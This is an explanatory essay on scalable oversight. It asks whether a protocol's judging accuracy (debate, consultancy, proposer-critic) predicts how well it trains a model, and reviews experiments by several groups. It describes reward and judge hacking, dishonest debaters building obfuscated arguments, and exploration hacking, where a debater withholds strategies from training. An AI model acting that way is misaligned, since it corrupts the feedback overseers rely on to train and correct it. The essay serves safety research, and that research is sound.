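# Whether an oversight protocol's judging accuracy predicts its value as a training signal

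## Two ways to score an oversight protocol

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on tasks where they outperform their supervisors. Its main tools are oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures by which a weaker judge, helped by AI output, assesses a stronger model's answer. The judge may be a person or a smaller language model. The best-known protocol is debate, in which two models argue against each other before the judge. Researchers mostly compare protocols by how often the judge reaches the right verdict, but the protocols are also meant to supply the feedback that trains the stronger model.

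Feedback matters because developers shape a language model largely by rating its outputs and adjusting the model to make highly rated outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is a book-length introduction to the method. RLHF works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if they cannot, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

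On average, it takes six tosses of a fair coin to get two heads in a row. A tempting wrong answer is four, because two given tosses both land heads one time in four. A strong model could write a fluent defence of either answer, and a judge who has never studied probability might well find the defence of four easier to follow.

### The protocols

The simplest way to use a weak judge is to ask it the question directly. Experimenters call this direct question-answering and use it as a baseline because it shows how well the judge does without help.

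Consultancy adds one model, which argues for an answer with no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it to compare with debate. In their version, the experimenter picks the consultant's side at random, so on half the questions the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer (here, four). They designed it as a worst-case form of RLHF, in which the experimenter deliberately adds the dishonesty. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50%.

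Real models choose their own answers, and Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposes a baseline in which the consultant also chooses which side to defend. Roger argues that a consultant trained to be convincing will learn to pick whichever side it can defend best. It will end up on the right side whenever the best argument for the truth convinces that particular judge more than the best argument for the falsehood, but it will defend the falsehood if that is easier. Roger also notes that open consultancy closely resembles ordinary RLHF for instruction-following, so it is the more realistic baseline for debate to beat.

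In debate, one copy of the model argues for six and another for four, and after a set number of rounds the judge picks a number. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way of training models, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. The coin question illustrates this. Suppose the average were four. After a first head, the next toss ends the game half the time and otherwise sends you back to the start, so the average number of tosses left is 1 + ½ × 4 = 3. From the start, the first toss leaves you at the start half the time and one head up the other half, so the average is 1 + ½ × 4 + ½ × 3 = 4.5, which contradicts the assumed four. Starting with six, the same steps give six. A judge who couldn't have set up the problem can still check that arithmetic.

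As with consultancy, the experimenter may assign both sides or leave one open. In the open debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), one debater defends the answer the model would have given by itself, and the other must defend the opposing answer.

Unlike the protocols above, proposer-critic debate doesn't need two candidate answers written in advance. A proposer writes its own solution, a critic assesses or attacks it, and the judge decides whether the proposer's answer is right. The critic's instructions vary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version in which the critic may agree or disagree with the proposer, and both can win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trains with a version in which the critic earns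 whatever share of the reward the proposer loses, so it gains by attacking even when the proposer gives the correct answer, six. In a longer variant, the proposer can write a rebuttal before the judge decides.

Here the judge decides whether a single answer is right, instead of choosing between two answers, such as six and four, one of which is right by construction. This change matters for scoring because "yes" is usually the correct verdict if the proposer gets most questions right.

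### Judging accuracy and training value

A protocol's judging accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is correct. To measure it, an experimenter takes questions with known answers, prompts models to play the protocol's roles, shows the judge the resulting transcripts and counts the correct verdicts. No model is trained in the process, so the transcripts are a fixed sample of how the models argued when prompted.

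Training value is how good the answers of the policy (the model being trained) become when the protocol supplies its labels or reward. To measure it, the experimenter has to train the policy, then ask it new questions and grade its answers against the truth. For the coin question, judging accuracy measures whether the judge says "six" after reading a debate, while training value measures whether the trained model gets the next probability problem right without an opponent or a judge.

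The protocol is normally discarded after training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that accompanies the paper of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at deployment they keep only the proposer's first response. The critic's speeches and the judge's verdicts therefore matter only through what the proposer learns from them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton conclude that a critic that lies is acceptable as long as the pressure it exerts makes the proposer's first answer correct and honest.

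*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes training methods from inference-time mechanisms, which catch false statements by a finished model. Judging accuracy is close to what you want for catching false statements, but it is at best an intermediate quantity for training.

Scoring a protocol by its training value also has unresolved problems. Most experiments grade only the final answer, so a policy can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still get full marks. Accuracy can also rise during training and then fall, which leaves a choice between reporting the peak and the end point. The end point often matters more in practice because, according to the 2026 paper, a developer without true answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks and so cannot stop there.

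### From a verdict to a change in the model

A judge's verdicts can train the policy in several ways. In supervised finetuning, the model trains to reproduce a set of examples that the judge has accepted, so if the judge accepts a solution ending in "six", the model trains to imitate that solution. (In weak-to-strong generalization, a related set-up, the strong model learns directly from a weaker model's labels.) In preference training, the judge picks one of two solutions to the same question, and training raises the probability of the chosen solution relative to the rejected one.

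In reinforcement learning, the policy writes many answers, each answer gets a score, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers. When an AI judge gives the scores, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In its simplest form, the judge reads only the question and the proposer's answer, which Elasky and colleagues treat as equivalent to a consultancy with no further argument. Debate changes what the judge reads before it scores. In the 2026 Google DeepMind set-up, the judge votes eight times on each transcript and the reward is the average. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

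Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the judge out and checks the answer against the truth. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and gave the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Here x is the question, y is the policy's answer, and v is the verification function, which for the coin question would return 1 for "six" and 0 for anything else. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Replacing v with the judge's score gives a form of RLAIF.

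Judges are needed because much of what people want from a model has no checker; Brown-Cohen and Kenton give writing quality and open-ended research as examples. Experiments on oversight nevertheless tend to use mathematics or code, where the correct answers are available, and hide those answers from the training process. Training with RLVR on the same questions then shows roughly how much the policy could have improved with a perfect reward. This helps in interpreting a protocol's result, since a gain of two points is large if perfect labels would have added four, but small if they would have added forty.

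A judge makes mistakes, and training reinforces behavior that exploits them. Reward hacking is gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task better. Judge hacking is reward hacking in which the error is a weakness of the judge. Suppose the judge is a little too ready to accept any solution that cites a named theorem. If a policy wrongly answers "four", cites a theorem, and is rewarded, the next update makes citing theorems more common, and soon the policy cites them everywhere. Either debater can hack the judge. A critic does so when it wins by raising spurious objections to the correct answer, "six".

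How far this goes depends on optimization pressure, meaning how strongly selection or training favours outputs that score well with the judge. A judge faces little of this pressure when it labels one batch of answers once, but a lot when it scores every answer in a long reinforcement learning run, because the policy can try again after each verdict.

### Measuring the judge

Plain accuracy is a poor guide when the judge's task is to accept or reject a single answer. Suppose a proposer answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 80%, and so does a judge that accepts 68 of the 80 right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

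| | Accepts everything | Checks the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 15% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.42 |

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate the weakness of judge accuracy with a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are right often enough that OpenTrust would beat real protocols on this measure, even though it provides no oversight.

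The two judges differ in the other rows. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Elasky and colleagues argue that false positives do more damage in training because they reinforce flawed reasoning, whereas false negatives only withhold reward from good answers. That seems right for occasional errors, but less so if a critic learns to get nearly every answer rejected, because the policy can learn little from a reward that is almost always zero.

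F1 is a score for one class of verdict. For the class "correct" it equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts right answers accepted, FP wrong answers accepted and FN right answers rejected. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of this score and the F1 for the class "incorrect", so a judge that never rejects an answer gets zero for one of the two classes. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because protocols can change how readily a judge agrees, and accuracy would favor a judge that defaults to the more common verdict.

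The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) also needs TN, the wrong answers rejected:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{A \times R \times C \times W}}$$

A and R are the numbers of answers the judge accepted and rejected, and C and W are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the verdicts carry no information about the truth. For the judge that accepts everything, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as zero. The 2026 paper uses MCC for two reasons. It detects hacking both by a proposer who gets wrong answers accepted and by a critic who gets right ones rejected. It also changes less than accuracy does when the balance of right and wrong answers shifts, as it will during training if the policy learns.

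### The question in exact terms

Suppose the judge, the starting policy and the set of questions are fixed, and only the protocol varies. Each protocol p then has two scores. J(p) is its judging accuracy on transcripts from the untrained models, or one of the stricter judge metrics, and T(p) is the policy's accuracy on fresh questions after training with p. If debate has a higher J than consultancy, does it also have a higher T? And do the two rankings agree over a whole set of protocols, including those with similar scores?

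Much research assumes that a protocol's judging accuracy, J, predicts its value as a training signal, T. Measuring J takes only model outputs and a judge, while measuring T takes at least one training run per protocol, and usually several. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues explicitly used judge accuracy, measured without training, as a proxy for a protocol's value as a training signal, and warned that proper training experiments might give different results.

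T also depends on how long training lasts, so the ranking of protocols can change with the length of the run. J changes during training too, because the policy's solutions change and the critic's attacks change with them, so a judge that was accurate on early transcripts may be less accurate on later ones. The 2026 paper therefore measures the judge's MCC throughout training and uses a falling MCC as its working definition of reward hacking. Even before anyone looks at the policy's own answers, a protocol that ranks first on transcripts from before training can rank lower on the ones that training produces.

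## Why the two scores can differ

Judging accuracy is an average over the answers the policy gives now. Suppose 2% of those answers share a mistake that the judge finds persuasive. Even if the judge accepts all of them, its accuracy drops by only two points. But if the judge rewards answers with this mistake more than correct ones, training makes the mistake more common, and it can end up in most of the policy's answers.

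### How training reweights answers

This effect has an exact form. Take one question, let p(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives answer y, and let r(y) be the average reward that y earns from the judge. If training maximizes average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, as in the *Tulu 3* objective, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

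where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) contains the derivation, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof. For any policy π, the objective works out to a constant minus KL(π‖π*)/β, and the KL term is zero only when π and π* are the same policy. Here β measures optimization pressure. It is the inverse of the penalty coefficient in the *Tulu 3* formula, which unfortunately goes by the same letter, so a penalty of 0.5 there means β = 2 here, and a penalty of 0.01 means β = 100.

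Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}\,e^{\beta\,(r(a)-r(b))}$$

Only the difference in reward between answers to the same question matters, so adding 0.1 to every reward changes nothing. The effect of a small difference grows exponentially with β.

The formula describes where training would settle, but real runs often stop before that point. It also treats each question separately, whereas a real policy can learn a trick on one question and use it on others.

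### A worked example

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, 48% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 2% are wrong but appeal to the judge, perhaps because they cite a named theorem. Two protocols, X and Y, accept them at these (made-up) rates:

| Kind of answer | Share at the start | X accepts | Y accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary wrong | 48% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
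| Wrong but appealing | 2% | 0.95 | 0.25 |

X has a judging accuracy of 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.48 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 88.3%, and Y has 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 77.5%. Most published comparisons would rank X well ahead of Y. The reweighting formula gives the following.

| β | Policy accuracy, X | Policy accuracy, Y | Judging accuracy, X | Judging accuracy, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% | 88% | 78% |
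| 2 | 81% | 75% | 87% | 79% |
| 20 | 90% | nearly 100% | 82% | 80% |
| 100 | 14% | nearly 100% | 17% | 80% |

With light training, X is the better protocol, as its judging accuracy suggests, but Y overtakes it at a β of about 4.8. The accuracy of X's policy peaks at 94% when β is 7 and then falls, because X scores an appealing wrong answer 0.95 and a correct one only 0.90. The wrong answer starts out 25 times less likely than a correct one, but at β = 100 the 0.05 difference multiplies its relative odds by e⁵, or about 148, so the wrong answer becomes more likely. Under Y, no wrong answer scores within 0.5 of a correct one, so the policy keeps improving as β increases.

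At β = 20, X still judges more accurately than Y (82% against 80%) but trains a worse policy, so measuring the judge again at that point would not have revealed the problem. The reward would not reveal it either, because at β = 100 X accepts 94% of the policy's answers although only 14% are right. Researchers call this rise and fall overoptimization when it happens with learned reward models.

Making the mistake rarer helps surprisingly little. The appealing wrong answer becomes as likely as the correct one when the optimization pressure β reaches ln(25)/0.05, or about 64. If the starting policy gave the wrong answer once in a million tries instead of once in fifty, making it 20,000 times rarer, the threshold would rise only about fourfold, to about 262. The size of the mistake's lead in reward matters much more, since doubling that lead halves the threshold.

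The penalty on drift protects the policy here only by keeping β low. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a reward's errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge overestimates are not vanishingly rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while doing no better than the starting model. The theorem doesn't cover this example directly, because a judge's acceptance rate can't exceed 1. The reward models measured in the paper also appeared to have light tails.

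### What one accuracy figure mixes together

Judging accuracy is an average, so a rare mistake hardly changes it. If X accepted the appealing answers at 0.05 instead of 0.95, its judging accuracy would rise by only 1.8 points, from 88.3% to 90.1%, but its trained policy at β = 100 would go from 14% correct to nearly 100%.

A judge can be accurate but useless at ranking answers to the same question, or inaccurate but good at ranking them. For example, suppose a judge can tell easy questions from hard ones but can't tell whether a solution is correct. It accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one. If the policy gets 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones right, the judge is 90% accurate. But every answer to a given question earns the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from training.

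A judge that accepts 10% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones is right 54% of the time on a balanced set, barely better than chance. But it still ranks correct answers above wrong ones on average, so the formula takes a policy from 50% correct to 83% at β = 20 and to above 99.9% at β = 100.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach the same conclusion for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard training algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. In their model, the share of wrong answers shrinks whenever the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate and grows whenever it is lower. The size of the gap affects only how fast the share changes. In their training runs on Python problems, with artificial errors in the reward, the direction of change reversed at the predicted point.

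According to the equations, a policy that is 50% right learns about one sixth as fast with the 10%/2% judge as with a perfect judge. In practice, this judge also rejects all the answers in a group of eight, half of them right, about 61% of the time, and the policy then learns nothing from that group.

Rad and colleagues assume that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, which isn't true in the worked example. Averaged over all wrong answers, X's false positive rate is 13.4%, far below its true positive rate of 90%, so their rule would predict steady progress. The prediction fails because of the 2% of answers that are wrong but that X accepts more often than correct ones.

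The balance of false positives and false negatives also matters when errors cluster. If errors fall evenly, the formula treats the 10%/2% judge exactly like one that accepts 98% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, since both are 54% accurate and have an eight-point gap. With clustered errors, a judge that wrongly rejects one style of correct solution pushes the policy toward other correct solutions, which does little harm. A judge that wrongly accepts one style of wrong solution can pull the whole policy toward that style. This supports Elasky and colleagues' view that false positives do more damage in training, but it also suggests a limit, since false positives that the policy can't learn to produce are much less dangerous.

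Two checkers with the same error rate may produce different policies, depending on how their errors are distributed. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and randomly inverted the test results for whole groups of answers. The trained model's average score was 0.890 with no inversions, stayed within about 0.01 of that with up to 20% of groups inverted, and fell about 0.02 short at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow somewhat larger losses. When they inverted the results for 10% of individual answers instead of 10% of groups, the best score was 0.864 rather than 0.891, but that comparison rests on only a few runs.

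Consistent errors harm training more than random ones. In the controlled experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker always misjudged answers with a certain property, and training slowed, plateaued or collapsed depending on the property. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, associates plateaus and collapse with false positives that the policy can exploit, and finds that random errors mostly delay learning.

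*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), by contrast, reports training runs with ordinary, weak test suites in which the share of wrong programs among the rewarded answers stayed flat or fell. Even so, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. These were concentrated in certain tasks, which the overall averages concealed. One explanation, based on the odds formula, is that a wrong program that passes every test earns the same reward as a correct one, so it has no advantage for training to amplify. This result may not carry over to oversight protocols, because a judge who reads prose can prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

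Stability is how well the judge holds up as the policy changes. In the worked example, X's accuracy falls from 88% to 17% because the mix of answers changes, even though the judge doesn't. But a fall in accuracy isn't proof of failure. The 10%/2% judge's accuracy falls from 54% to 10% as the policy becomes perfect, because the judge rejects nine out of ten correct answers and eventually all the answers are correct. Its MCC also falls, from 0.17 when the policy is half right to 0.03 when the policy is 99% right, so a falling MCC is a weaker sign of hacking when the policy is already nearly always right. In real training, the policy also writes answers that the starting model would almost never have written, and no test on the starting model's answers covers those.

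### Why debate might withstand the pressure

So far this section has treated the judge's acceptance rates as fixed while the policy learns to exploit them. Debate adds an opponent that also learns. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) define debate as a zero-sum game, in which one agent wins what the other loses.

Suppose X were such a game. When the policy gives the appealing wrong answer, its opponent earns only 0.05. An opponent that found an objection exposing the mistake could gain as much as 0.95, and it gets more practice the more often the policy repeats the mistake. The acceptance rate of 0.95 should therefore be temporary. The reward for an answer tends toward its acceptance rate under the best available attack, so training favors correct answers if they survive attack better than wrong ones do. The opponent also gains by talking the judge out of a correct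 answer, so it matters how well correct answers survive attack as well as how often wrong ones are exposed.

The condition is close to the claim that Irving and colleagues' argument depends on, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, they hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone). They call the claim empirical and expect its truth to depend on the judge and the setting.

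"AI Safety via Debate" proves a theorem about an idealized version of debate, in which the judge is a simple algorithm and the debaters have unlimited ability. A judge that checks a single agent's answers can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Debate with optimal play lets the same judge handle problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

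In their example of counting primes, Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice splits that half and Bob chooses again, until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The judge never has to count anything, but Bob has to know which half to choose.

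A small experiment tested the idea under optimization pressure. The researchers trained a judge network to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels, then froze it. Two debaters, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, took turns revealing pixels. Both had full access to the judge and searched thousands of continuations for each move. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. After six-pixel debates, it sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of images, counting only images where the honest debater beat all nine possible lies.

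The result is encouraging, but the debaters could only choose which pixels to show and couldn't falsify them, and no policy learned to answer questions. The judge's errors were fairly scattered with random pixels, but in the debates most successful lies persuaded it that the digit was an 8 or a 9. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time.

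### Arguments too large to check

The prime-counting debate works because Bob can find the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported debates between people in which the honest debater often couldn't find the mistake. A dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

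A quick test can show that the product of two large secret primes is not prime, but finding its factors is believed to be infeasible. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and asserts that each range contains no factor. At least one of those assertions must be false. To win, the honest debater has to identify a range that contains a factor, which amounts to factoring the number. It can truthfully say only that there is a mistake somewhere and that each range is probably fine.

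Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool anyone, since a judge could learn that factoring is harder than testing. They were more worried about the physics questions they had been using, for which they could build similar arguments without an obvious giveaway. They do this by picking a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, arguing that it supports the answer, and repeating. The judge then sees a long argument that looks almost the same as an honest argument for a difficult truth, except that its steps check out nearly always rather than always.

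When models make arguments that the judge cannot check, training no longer rewards right answers more than wrong ones. If the judge trusts such arguments, it accepts false conclusions, and if it distrusts them, true conclusions earn no reward. A judging experiment with prompted models might never show this problem, because models that haven't been trained to win have little reason to argue this way.

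One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that in such a protocol, the side arguing for the correct answer always has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing time. The paper offers this result as a justification for training by self-play. The drawback is length, which short debates were meant to avoid.

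*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate that stays short and changes who has to find the flaw. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and predicts whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. A human judges the last subclaim. The prover gains mainly by finding an error in the estimator's probabilities and correctly predicting its direction.

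Suppose an argument rests on ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can answer that one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only ten percentage points, so the prover gains little. Under the older rules, the estimator would have lost because it couldn't identify the false subclaim.

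The protocol needs honest arguments to be stable. In a ρ-stable argument, if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. If honest arguments are stable enough and the prover can answer its own subclaims, the prover answers almost all questions correctly at equilibrium. A verdict that a drug works, backed by two thirds of the studies, has ρ = 4. The guarantee is much weaker for a proof in which every step must hold. Repeatedly halving a 1,024-step proof takes ten rounds, each with ρ = 2, and the theorem then guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/2,048. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in how an earlier version of the theorem defined stability.

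Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the payoffs favor correct answers on average, which is a guarantee about training value. They explicitly don't prove that the judge can tell who is right on each question, and they think the weaker kind of guarantee is necessary. A protocol could therefore do poorly in a judging experiment and still be a good source of reward.

The theorem doesn't establish how many true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, pointed out that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth, but that a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. Barnes, commenting on their post, praised the formal work but didn't think it should much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol keeps obfuscated arguments from misleading the judge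 by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, including honest ones in which errors can accumulate. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment.

In the proof, the estimator's computing budget grows with q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, that factor is about ten billion. This is an upper bound, and a trained model might need far less, but "comparable effort" remains theoretical for now.

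### Whether training finds the equilibrium

All these results describe play at or near equilibrium, which training may not reach. *AI safety via debate* describes a possible failure in which both agents learn to be honest and to point out flaws, then forget how to point out lies because neither tells any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. The agents also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger liar could make claims that its opponent can't refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always trains against an opponent that has caught up with it.

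Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Their safety case makes four main claims: training has reached an approximate equilibrium, the system rarely errs at such an equilibrium, its error rate stays low in deployment, and the remaining errors can't cause a disaster. They use judging experiments as evidence that human judges have limited systematic error, which supports only part of the second claim. In line with the experiments on imperfect checkers, they expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. They don't know how low systematic error has to be.

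Their first claim has little support so far. It requires that good strategies exist for models with realistic computing power, and that training has settled on the right ones. The best theoretical evidence they cite comes from games small enough to write out as a table, and debate between language models is too large for that. Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a particular counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Judging accuracy could look excellent throughout, because the transcripts would contain only the arguments the models chose to make. Buhl and colleagues suggest a partial test, which is to freeze the prover, keep training its opponent, and see whether the prover's reward drops. If it does, the opponent had been holding back or had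 not finished learning, and the earlier rewards were too high.

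## Judging experiments: which protocols win when nothing is trained

Testing whether training reaches an equilibrium requires a training run, so most researchers have instead measured judging accuracy on transcripts from prompted models. In these experiments, debate usually leads to higher accuracy than a consultant who defends a randomly assigned answer. Its advantage over other baselines depends on the task, the models and the scoring method.

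### Reading questions with the story hidden

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reported the clearest win for debate. They used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and asked the judge to choose between the right answer and a tempting distractor. The debaters could read and quote from the story, which the judge couldn't read, and a tool marked quotes as verified if they matched the text. In the consultancy baseline, the consultant defended each answer in turn.

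| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language-model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading. In two thirds of the debates that people misjudged, the honest debater had picked its quotes badly. When people misjudged a consultancy, it was usually because they couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer.

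In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran a similar experiment on QuALITY, with less consistent results. When people argued, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When AI models argued, the figures were 78% and 80%, no real difference.

Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by having them write several drafts of each argument (16 in the main experiment) and having a second model pick the draft it expected the judge to find most convincing. Like the judge, the second model couldn't see the story. The selection never used the correct answers, so it works like a light form of training against the judge. They then ranked 20 debaters by how often they won. The stronger the debater, the more accurate the judge was when two copies of that debater argued. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive, because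 selection had helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for the truth, which left more room to improve at arguing for falsehoods.

So the ranking of the two protocols held under mild optimization pressure, and the gap widened. Khan and colleagues concluded that training models to win debates might make them more truthful, but left the training itself to future work. They also warned that their result depends on verified quotes, because without them a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct. In another test, judges did better with the quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. Much of debate's advantage on this task may therefore come from the debaters searching the text, which doesn't help a judge who can already see the whole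 text.

### Questions with nothing hidden

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the comparison on nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In three tasks, the judge could not see an article. Nothing was hidden from the judge in the other six, which included school mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science.

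Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks when the consultant's side was assigned. Results against direct question-answering were mixed. On the tasks with a hidden article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, though every judge did better when it could read the article. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them.

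Kenton and colleagues then let the consultant argue for the answer it would have chosen anyway. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 84%, compared with 50% when the experimenter assigns the sides. Debate's lead in overall accuracy disappeared. Open consultancy beat open debate on the hidden-article tasks. On the others, it matched open debate for the strongest judge and beat it for the weaker ones.

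Judges were still much better in open debate than in consultancy at noticing when the stronger model had picked the wrong answer, though a little worse at accepting its answer when it was right. Kenton and colleagues think that noticing the stronger model's mistakes may matter most for training. You could therefore rank either protocol first from the same transcripts, depending on whether you measure overall accuracy or how often judges notice mistakes. Overall accuracy favours consultancy because the consultant is usually right, but a judge's verdicts are useless for training if the judge simply believes the consultant.

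The judge wasn't noticeably more accurate when debaters drafted four arguments and kept the most persuasive one, or when debates ran for three rounds instead of one. Kenton and colleagues called both results mildly negative signs for debate as a training method, though they thought trained models might learn to make better use of the later rounds. The drafts result appears to conflict with Khan and colleagues' findings, probably because the two studies selected drafts differently. Kenton and colleagues let the debater's own model pick the draft, whereas Khan and colleagues used a selector that matched the judge and found that accuracy dropped when it didn't match.

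They also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. On the logic puzzles, 11 of the 12 failures came from the judge's own reasoning errors. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't act on it.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that what matters is the equilibrium training would reach, which they hadn't tested, and that win rates between prompted models give little evidence about it. Their debaters had also been trained with RLHF, which rewards honesty among other things and may have made them unusually poor at defending falsehoods.

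### Debate as a way of labelling answers

Elasky and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment to resemble the point in training where a judge assigns a reward. The judge sees both the problem and the proposer's solution, and its verdict is the label that a training run would use. The critic may agree with the proposer, and the main baseline is open consultancy. They used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from a few example grids and applying it exactly.

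Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge from the same family. The gap in ability was sometimes large. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles unaided, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Their companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which they rewrote in June, lists the judge's macro-F1 for each format. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict, as a range over two versions of each protocol.

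| Debater and judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points (95% interval) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 78–88% | 91–100% |
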